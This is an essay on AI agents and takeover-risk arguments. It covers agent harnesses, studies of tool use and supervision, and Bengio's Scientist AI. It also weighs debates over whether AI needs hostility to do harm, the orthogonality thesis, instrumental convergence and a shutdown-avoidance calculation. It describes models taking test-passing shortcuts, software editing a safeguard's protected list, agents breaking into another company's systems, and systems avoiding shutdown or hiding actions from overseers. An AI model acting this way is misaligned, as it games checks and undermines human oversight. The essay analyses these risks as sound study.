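Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test. The model receives text that states the goal, lists the available tools and explains how to request one. It responds with a request to run the test, written in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. The model can't run anything itself, so a surrounding program, often called the harness, reads the request, checks whether the user's settings allow it, runs the test and adds the error message to the text. The model receives the longer text and requests a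 file, then a change to one line, then another test. The harness stops when the model returns a message without a request.

An agent needs memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, the harness may save notes to a file and reload them, so that the model still has the goal and the main findings when the early steps no longer fit in its input.

Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, separates three properties of agents in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Stein uses *autonomy* to mean how much an agent does without outside direction, which depends on how people configure it. Goal complexity depends on the model and its memory. The *action space*, the set of things the agent can do in the world, depends on its tools and permissions, so a misaligned model that can only analyse data may deceive its user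 but can't delete a database.

Karnofsky's distinction survives in this design. The model proposes an action, the harness executes it, and a person can always review the proposal in between. Karnofsky was right that programmers could keep the two steps apart, but he didn't foresee that the pause between them would become a setting. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off. Doing so changes the same software, running the same model, from something close to a tool into something that is plainly an agent.

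Some products now go further. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes setups in which an orchestrating program turns a backlog of tasks into continuous work for several agents. People step in only when something fails, which he calls "management by exception".

### The study of 177,436 agent tools

An agent can only do what its tools allow, so Stein measured the spread of agents by tracking the tools developers published for them between November 2024 and February 2026. He used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools.

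Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and the Smithery registry, and found 73,338 possible servers. He removed duplicates and entries that nobody had starred, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check whether the rest were real servers. He kept those with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers and 177,436 tools.

The same model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers from two large software registries.

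Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools matter because an agent can use them for almost anything, including downloading malware, whereas a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk and a company can block it. General-purpose tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads.

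Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported jobs with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. The main exception was finance, where the number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, tools tended to support smaller jobs like processing images rather than decisions like authorising prescriptions.

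Agents also help make tools for other agents. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. He counted only clearly labelled assistance, so the real share is probably higher. Part of the rise, though, could come from developers labelling it more often.

The headline figure is an imprecise measure of use because it is based on downloads. Stein assumes that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it, so if a server has one popular tool and nine that agents ignore, all ten are counted equally. The counts leave out tools that companies build for themselves, servers that run remotely and connectors already built into chatbots. Stein notes that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. On Smithery, which records actual use, IT tools had about 80% of the total instead of 90%, so software work does dominate,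 but somewhat less than the downloads suggest.

The 27% also describes only a few early adopters, because MCP appeared in November 2024 and Stein counted only about 4,888 public tools in January 2025. Even with these reservations, a move from 27% to 65% is too large to dismiss as noise. Developers who had plenty of tools for reading data have increasingly installed tools that change things.

### How much freedom users give their agents

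We can't tell from an action tool's installation whether anyone supervises it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' own systems made through the company's models, as well as how people used Claude Code.

In the median Claude Code turn, the agent worked on its own for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in.

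The customers' systems showed the same effect as the 20-step example. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Overall, 73% of the calls seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. This is fairly good news for anyone who expects people to stay in control, but 0.8% of a million is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the risk depends on what they were. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often couldn't see whether a person checked the result later or whether the episode was a simulation.

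Anthropic followed this with *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The study estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it misses the least supervised agents.

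Both studies come from a company that sells agents, and they cover only one company's models. Stein cites an independent survey with similar results, in which 68% of deployers let their agents take only a limited number of steps, typically ten at most, before a person intervened. The typical agent of early 2026 was therefore closely supervised, but a small and growing number had much more freedom.

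### Where the capable models run

The popular image of AI inside a phone or a power grid suggests that the intelligence sits there too. For the most capable models, the memory requirements make this nearly impossible. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and some large models have about a trillion of them. Engineers can compress each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. The parameters alone then take up

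10¹² × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB).

A typical phone has 8 to 16 GB of memory for everything it runs, so the model is at least 30 times too large. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but this mainly saves computation rather than memory, since the next word may need different parameters. Devices therefore mostly use such models over a network.

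Small models can run on the device. A phone with 4 GB set aside could hold about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and models of that size are improving as developers train them on the outputs of larger ones. The harness is smaller still and can run almost anywhere. An agent may therefore be partly in the device and partly in the network, with its model in a data centre, its harness on a laptop, and its tools on several companies' servers.

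The optimistic picture fits industrial equipment best. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes, such as those at a dam or a water treatment works. The guidance uses a standard scheme with levels from 0 (sensors and motors) to 5 (company-wide business networks). Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models. For example, some controllers run a small pre-trained model that spots abnormal readings, and other models forecast when a machine will need maintenance. Language models and agents typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

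An agent that reads exported data has no direct control over a valve. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of narrow permission. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* notes that the agencies also stressed human decision-making and failsafes. However, the scheme describes typical uses, and the agencies didn't count how many plants follow it.

Officials expect agents to move closer to important systems. When CISA (2026) announced further guidance in May 2026, it said agentic AI was increasingly part of "mission-critical environments". In that guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from five countries advised organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. They also recommended starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks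 and called human oversight an essential prerequisite, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. By October 2026, the US National Security Agency was reporting that organisations were increasingly adding AI to operational technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. This doesn't show how much of that AI consists of agents.

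### Bengio's proposal to leave agency out

Agents are still something people choose to build, and Yoshua Bengio thinks they should choose differently. He and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in February 2025, and that June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit organisation, to develop it. The system would explain and predict without having goals about what happens in the world. One part would propose theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Instead of committing to the likeliest theory, it would weigh them all:

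*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data)

Suppose the pressure in a pipe is falling, and the system gives a 70% probability to a leak and 30% to a faulty sensor. An operator asks whether raising the pressure would burst the pipe. If the chance of a burst is 40% with a leak and 1% with a faulty sensor, the system calculates 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 28%, and has no preference about whether the operator goes ahead.

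Karnofsky's proposed tool could contain any kind of planner, as long as it stopped before acting. Bengio worries about the model itself, because training on human behaviour and approval may give it goals of its own, such as self-preservation. He wants a training method that produces only honest predictions.

Somebody could still put a Scientist AI in the same kind of loop and keep asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio's design can't prevent this, so it also needs rules about who may use the system and how. Yudkowsky's story about the patient points to another problem, which is that people act on predictions, and a prediction can help make itself true. Lacking a preference isn't enough if the system's training rewards answers that come true after people have read them.

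In practice, nobody can also list every theory that might explain the data about a real power grid, so a neural network has to approximate the sum over those theories, and the approximation may be worst in unfamiliar situations. The 2025 proposal was a design and a research plan, with no large working system to show how serious this problem would be. It therefore supports the claim that non-agentic AI is possible much more strongly than the claim that Scientist AI can match the best agents.

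Bengio's answer to the commercial pressure is that a Scientist AI could work alongside agents as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block it if the probability is too high. This might fail against an agent that tries many harmful plans, because small chances of error add up over many attempts, as they do over many deployments. A guardrail would still be much faster than human review. If each check took six seconds, the 20-step task would take 22 minutes instead of 220, and a company that switched the checks off would save only two minutes.

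## Whether a system needs hatred to do harm

Companies are building agents, some of which run for hours with little supervision. An optimist can accept this and still ask why such an agent would turn on anyone, since people and animals fight for reasons rooted in their evolution, and software has no such history.

### The argument from evolution

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made this case in 2019, in the Scientific American article that discusses Skynet and HAL. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

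1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, not the goal.
2. Animals got their drive to survive, and in some species to dominate others, from natural selection.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct.
4. Therefore an AI, however intelligent, will not decide of its own accord to take over.

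Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals as evidence that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They expect people to turn AI into weapons and can imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but under human command.

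The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thought that stories of machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and found it telling that few people who predict doom imagine AI developing along female lines. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he compared the worry to a fear that jet planes, because they outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He argued that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an American comic strip, which are so obliging that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

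Rodney Brooks argued in Robohub in 2014 that an AI would need both intent and an understanding of human goals, motivations and behaviour to be evil towards humans. He said deep learning, the training method behind most of the recent progress, gave machines neither. His company's factory robot, Baxter, stopped when it bumped into a person, but it had no concept that covered both the person in its way and the person who trained it. Brooks thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, and he expected malevolent AI to take centuries.

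These are good answers to the idea that a machine becomes ambitious just by getting smarter, which is roughly what happens to Skynet. But Zador and LeCun's conclusion also depends on the premise that only an evolved drive could lead a system to seize control or hurt people, which they don't argue for. They write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", and some of those goals might be easier to reach by harming somebody.

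LeCun made the point about motives again in a 2024 TIME interview, saying that the smartest people don't want to dominate others. His interviewer, Billy Perrigo, replied that the people who do want to are the ones who end up in power. Perrigo's reply doesn't show that any AI will have this urge, but it does show that typical AI systems are the wrong ones to judge the risk by, just as we learn little about viruses by studying typical computer programs.

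### What has changed, and what LeCun says now

Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a robot to a broad understanding of the world like that of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. In 2018, Pinker knew of no project to build AGI and described existing programs as idiot savants. One had captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac.

Several companies now openly pursue AGI. A language model can discuss what people want and why they want it, and a harness lets the same model act. Anthropic's share prospectus credits its model Claude with over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026). The figure is the company's own, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems are idiot savants. People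 still dispute whether such models understand anything. For predicting harm, it matters more that they can forecast how people will react and that agents pursue the goals people give them. Neither ability is malevolence, but the argument that machines lack what malevolence would require is now much weaker.

Brooks's estimate of "centuries" was always the weakest part of his case. In the same essay, he cited a study of 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and the forecasts tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, but that applies equally to his own estimate.

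Other parts of Pinker's essay have held up better. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that a superintelligence that designed a faster chip would still have to manufacture it, and chip factories need energy, materials from around the world and a lot of time. Pinker also thought an AGI would be an impotent "brain in a vat" without human cooperation. That may be true, but people now routinely cooperate by giving agents passwords and internet access.

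LeCun has not changed his conclusion. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the summer's incidents with runaway agents "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and horribly designed. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said there that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear.

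According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects human-level AI within five to ten years, probably from designs that go beyond today's language models. He wants these systems to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, so that they are safe by construction, and compares this to how careful engineering and regulation make airliners safe.

LeCun also suspects the motives of people who warn about AI. In a post covered in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of hyping the dangers so that governments would ban open models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei has said that Anthropic never advocated such a ban. Settling this dispute would not help predict what an agent will do.

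LeCun's explanation of the incidents helps his opponents more than he seems to notice. If he means that OpenAI's models were pursuing their task, then he is describing software that broke into another company's computers, without orders to do so, because this served the task. On that reading, the software had no evolved drive or wish to dominate. He may well be right that a better sandbox would have contained the models, but in that case safety depended on the sandbox, and the models' lack of ill will did not protect Hugging Face.

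Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, draws the opposite lesson from the same break-in, but his explanation doesn't involve hatred either. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he treats autonomous action as the central threat because agents acting on their own could get past any company's defences. He calls the destruction of humanity an extreme case, but adds that even shutting down a banking system would be very serious.

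### The reply: harm as a by-product

The best-known answer to the argument from evolution is older than most of these essays. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that it might still take people apart because it had another use for their atoms. The passage assumes an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that could rearrange matter almost at will. People who quote the line usually leave out this enormous assumption.

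The argument that AI could harm people doesn't depend on it hating them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar explains Yudkowsky's view by comparing it to spraying ants on a kitchen bench. The person spraying probably doesn't hate the ants, which are just in the way. Yudkowsky later made the point in economic terms, in a list of statements that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. For a system that only wants to make paperclips, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost: the paperclips it could have made from them. Caplan (2016), though sceptical about the danger from AI, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

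Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) reply directly to the argument from evolution in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They imagine an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. It keeps the robot away from trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. The AI therefore does the work that fear of death does in a person, without feeling fear. They argue that "the danger arises from the work, not from the reason the work is done". Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so they expect a capable AI to do the work of acquiring them too, without being greedy.

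Their example does show that self-protective behaviour doesn't require a survival instinct. People also do many things they have no instinct to do. Nick Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which prevents trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else a person wants.

The step from dodging a truck to taking over resources is much bigger. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chess program can crush an opponent without feeling competitive. That is true, but in chess one player's win is by definition the other's loss, and how often the world is like that is an open question. A review of their book by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, finds their parables generally plausible on their face but argues that the many unknowns about future AI badly handicap the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares use *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different final goals give reason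 to pursue the same means, to justify the larger step, and that claim needs to be examined separately. The narrower point that harm doesn't require hatred holds without instrumental convergence.

### What the orthogonality thesis proves

Both sides rely on the orthogonality thesis, which Drexler also used in his case for services. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent, however intelligent, could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An extremely intelligent system could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

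One objection is that a highly intelligent being would discover what is good and feel moved to do it. This objection fails if the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs can never motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, however. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever else it takes to grasp them.

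The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and would schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely any of them is. Developers don't pick goals for their systems at random, and Bostrom lists the designers' competence as one basis for predicting what an AI will pursue. He adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing. So the thesis supports neither the claim that advanced AI will probably have terrible goals nor the claim that its makers can simply give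 it good ones.

Zador and LeCun's first premise and Pinker's statement that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" are both close to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Zador, LeCun and Pinker use this idea to argue that a smart machine needn't want power, while Bostrom uses it to argue that a smart machine needn't care about people. Both conclusions follow, and they are compatible.

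Bostrom also thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. Language models make this less clear. Their training begins with a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up human ideas of kindness or fairness before developers give them any task. They may or may not act on those ideas.

### The clinic and the power network

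The harm in such cases has little to do with malice, as an invented example shows. Suppose software balances supply and demand on a local power network. One winter evening, it can save 100 units of cost by delaying the charging of electric cars until midnight, or 130 units by also cutting power to a clinic. Cutting the clinic's power would cause its patients harm equivalent to 1,000 units.

Write *w* for the weight that the software's objective gives to harm. The two plans then score

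shift load only: 100

shift load and cut off the clinic: 130 − 1,000*w*

and the software cuts off the clinic if 130 − 1,000*w* > 100, which means if *w* < 0.03.

If the developers leave harm out of the objective, *w* is 0 and the clinic loses its power, which the software counts only as a further 30 units of savings. The clinic also loses power if the developers give harm a weight of 0.02, because the second plan still scores higher, at 110. At 0.05, that plan scores only 80, and the clinic keeps its supply. The full weight would be 1, so giving harm to patients one twentieth of its proper weight is enough to prevent the disaster.

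This should encourage optimists, because a system doesn't need perfect values to behave acceptably here. But the required weight equals the extra savings divided by the harm, so if cutting off the clinic saved an extra 600 units instead of 30, the required weight would rise from 0.03 to 0.6. A weight that is high enough on ordinary evenings may be too low when electricity is extremely expensive.

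The weight also applies only to the harm that the software measures. Suppose it estimates harm from the amount of electricity that customers don't receive. The clinic is a small building, so the estimate is 20 units rather than 1,000. Even with a full weight of 1, the harmful plan scores 130 − 20 = 110, and the software chooses it. Only a weight above 1.5 would prevent this. An engineer can change the weight in a minute, but somebody first has to notice that the measure leaves out the patients.

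The harmful plan scored best because its extra saving consists of the electricity that the clinic doesn't get. A plan that takes something from people will tend to score well whenever the objective counts the gain and ignores their loss. Software that compares a million plans under such an objective is therefore likely to choose a harmful one more often than it would by chance.

Hostility would be a negative weight. With *w* = −0.1, the 1,000 units of harm would add 100 points to the score. The software would then cut off the clinic even if doing so wasted 50 units, because it would score 50 + 100 = 150 instead of 100. Indifferent software would leave the clinic alone once cutting it off no longer raised its score. A hostile system is therefore worse. The argument from evolution gives some reason not to expect one by default, though training can sometimes produce hostile behaviour by other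 routes. But that argument gives no reason to rule out an indifferent system, whose weight is zero.

### Would an intelligent system know what people meant?

In an essay for Popular Science, Steven Pinker describes an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, without caring about the people who drown. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but "moronic" enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too dim to understand what people had asked for. In his view, intelligence consists of interpreting a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals, so these abilities are not extras that engineers might forget to install. He says that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by hoisting the man over its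 head only in a television comedy. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over* quotes him as saying that a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid".

He was right about the comedy robot. Today's chatbots rarely misread a request that badly, so a warning about AI that depends on absurdly literal machines is out of date. The reply has to apply to a system that understands people well.

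Suppose the company adds a second model to the grid software, which predicts whether the operators would approve of each plan. For cutting off the clinic, it correctly predicts a 0.1% chance of approval. If the objective still counts only savings, the software cuts off the clinic anyway. The prediction affects the choice only if somebody makes approval part of the objective. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals supports this conclusion, because a system can predict what people want without having the goal of doing it.

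Humans are an example of this gap. In summarising the case for worry, Agar notes that sex is pleasurable because the pleasure led our ancestors to have children. People who learn this still use contraceptives and go on pursuing the pleasure.

Pinker could answer that developers should make approval part of the score, and they largely do. They train chatbots on people's ratings, and coding agents on tests of whether a program works. This is much easier with a system that already understands intentions, because developers don't have to write down every exception. This is the best version of his objection, and it may explain why current models behave as well as they usually do.

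But training rewards whatever satisfies the rater or the test. Imagine 100 coding tasks, of which the system can honestly solve 80. On the other 20 it could take a shortcut that passes the test without doing what the user meant. If the reviewers catch half of the shortcuts and give them zero, honest work earns 80 points and a willingness to take shortcuts earns 80 + 10 = 90. Training then favours shortcuts, even though the system knows what the user meant. The reviewers can respond by deducting *c* points for every shortcut they catch. If they catch a share *d* of them, each attempt is worth

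(1 − *d*) − *dc*

on average, which is positive only if *d* < 1/(1 + *c*). A one-point penalty removes the incentive if reviewers catch at least half the shortcuts, while a nine-point penalty does so if they catch at least a tenth. Understanding works in both directions here. A system that understands people better can serve them better, and it can also predict better which shortcuts they will miss. Developers have seen models exploit their tests in practice, so the gap isn't only theoretical.

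Pinker also argued that engineers will build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors, and in 2015 he asked why an AI would want to disable them. The grid software could disable a safeguard without resenting it. Suppose a separate program blocks any cut to buildings on a protected list, and the software has permission to edit the list. If removing the clinic from the list takes one unit of effort, the harmful plan's score drops to 129, still above the alternative's 100. A table saw's guard is easier to keep in place, because the saw doesn't search for plans that score better with the guard off. Taking away the permission to edit the list would solve this particular problem, and it is the sort of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

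### Would an indifferent system bother with people?

If an AI really has no feelings about us, it could still harm us in the course of doing something else. A driver who is indifferent to hedgehogs has no wish to hit them, but he may run one over because he doesn't brake for it.

Even if people were poor targets, as a better version of the objection holds, a system that wanted more energy might still harm them. It could build solar panels in a desert, or perhaps one day mine asteroids, with far less trouble than fighting us, but it wouldn't have to choose. If the desert and the clinic both offer a gain that outweighs the effort and risk of taking it, a system that considers nothing else will take both. Horses are a discouraging precedent because their numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, though people had nothing against them. Many of the horses that remain are kept because people like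 having them around.

People can protect what they have if they can make a system lose more than it gains by taking it. If cutting off the clinic would lead an engineer to shut down the grid software, the software would lose the 100 units it saves every evening, so the extra 30 units would no longer be worth it. Oversight can therefore deter a system that doesn't care about anybody, if the system can't hide what it did or prevent the shutdown. Both conditions become harder to guarantee as systems become more capable.

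Agar (2016) argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that the thought experiments support only the claim that if a superintelligence forms the goal of driving humanity extinct, there is probably little we could do about it. They don't show that any superintelligence will form that goal, and only this would justify delaying research. Agar doesn't claim that an indifferent AI would ignore us.

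He thinks we can prevent the goal from forming because agency arrives by degrees. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't make and carry out a plan to go there. The first AI systems that act in the world will be clumsy, so people will notice their mistakes and correct them, much as parents correct a child. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming human-sized objects, somebody fixes it. Agar also expects many AI systems to develop together and keep one another in check. In his view, further progress raises the risk of extinction by AI from zero to low, and the benefits make this worth accepting, just as a healthy person may sensibly go jogging despite a slightly higher chance of a heart attack that morning. (The jogger, at least, is only risking his own heart.)

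Agar was right that agency would come gradually. Agents have moved from answering questions to working for minutes and then hours, with many visible failures along the way, many of which developers have corrected. But he was too optimistic about how easy corrections would be. He imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code, whereas a trained model's tendencies are spread over billions of parameters, and there is no single line of code that sets a goal and could be deleted. Developers have to retrain the model and then check whether the tendency is gone.

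His argument also treats the danger as a goal of harming people. In his examples, the superintelligence aims at extinction, the robot seeks out people to ram, and a medical system decides to give people cancer. The grid software has no goal concerning the clinic. A robot that rams people looks broken from the first day, but software that cuts costs by 130 units instead of 100 looks like an improvement to anyone who sees only the savings. People would probably still find out quickly in this case, because the clinic's director would complain the next morning, and an engineer could raise the weight that afternoon. If the same saving had come from slightly worse service to thousands of households, it might take years for anyone to trace the harm to the software.

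## Whether most goals give a reason to seek power

A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to avoid trucks, but this alone gives it no reason to take control of the street. People who expect capable AI to seek that kind of control usually rely on instrumental convergence.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

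In 2012, Nick Bostrom gave the version of the argument that philosophers usually quote. He held that five things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations": staying in existence, keeping the same goals, getting smarter, improving its technology and gaining resources. He concluded that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Later writers often group the five as power.

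### Useful means and likely behaviour

Bostrom's statement contains two claims, which Thorstad (2026) calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that some means would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means.

Power can help an agent achieve its goals without the agent being likely to seek it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only slow it down.

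An argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to seek these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and other values can limit how far someone goes to get money. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

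Instrumental convergence has a weak version, that power is often useful for achieving other goals, and a strong version, that capable systems will seek enough power to disempower people. The weak version is hard to deny, so the dispute is about whether anything supports the strong one.

### A theorem about most reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; conference version 2021), is the best-known attempt to formalize the idea mathematically. Partly in response to Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador's view that the worry comes from projecting human instincts onto machines, the paper examines whether a tendency to seek power could arise without those instincts.

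The model has a finite set of *states* the system can be in and *actions* that move it between them. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total reward. A discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count, because the model multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by *γ*ᵗ. At *γ* = 0 only the next state matters, and as *γ* approaches 1 only the long-run average reward matters.

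Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal system could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For a state *s*, it is

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*(*s*) is the best total the system could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, which it can no longer influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

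The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense of "most". Shuffling a reward function assigns the same numbers to different states. One action beats another for most reward functions if, whichever function we start from, the first action is better under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second is. This definition counts mathematically possible reward functions without measuring how often developers would produce each one.

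Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the action that leaves more futures open is optimal for most reward functions. The proof applies when those futures include a copy of the ones open after the other action. When only the long-run average reward counts, optimal policies also tend to end up in larger sets of final situations. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of scoring the game, including many unrelated to its real score.

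### The shutdown calculation

An example with four final states shows how the counting works. A system can let its operators turn it off, which leads to the state *off*, or it can stay on and choose between *A*, *B* and *C*. Suppose we draw a reward for each of the four states independently from the same continuous distribution, and only the final state's reward matters.

Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the chance of a tie is zero. The system does best by shutting down only if *off* has the highest reward, which has probability 1/4. Staying on is therefore optimal with probability 3/4. If staying on gives access to *n* states instead of three, the probability is

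*n*/(*n* + 1)

which is about 91% for ten states and 99.9% for a thousand.

We get the same answer by shuffling the rewards among the states. Four different rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to *off* in 6 of these and to *A*, *B* or *C* in the other 18. So even if we start from a reward function that favours shutdown, most of its shuffled versions don't.

Staying on is more likely to be the better option because the system can later choose among *A*, *B* and *C*. If one of the three were instead picked at random with equal odds, staying on would be worth the average of their random rewards. If the reward distribution is symmetric, this average is as likely to be below the reward for *off* as above it, so the probability that staying on is better would drop from 3/4 to 1/2.

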